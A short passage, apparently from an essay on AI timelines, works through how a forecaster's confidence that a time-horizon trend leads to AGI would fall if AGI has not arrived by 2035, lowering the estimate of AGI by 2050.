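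A miss ten years from now would matter more. Suppose a forecaster starts with the same *w* of 0.6 and thinks that, if the trend does lead to AGI, there is a 70% chance it will do so by the end of 2035. If AGI has not arrived by then, *w* falls to about 0.34, only 15 years remain for the other routes, and the probability of AGI by 2050 drops to 47%. It would drop further if the time horizon had by then passed 100 working years, since a system with such a long horizon that still wasn't AGI would be strong evidence that the trend does not lead to AGI.
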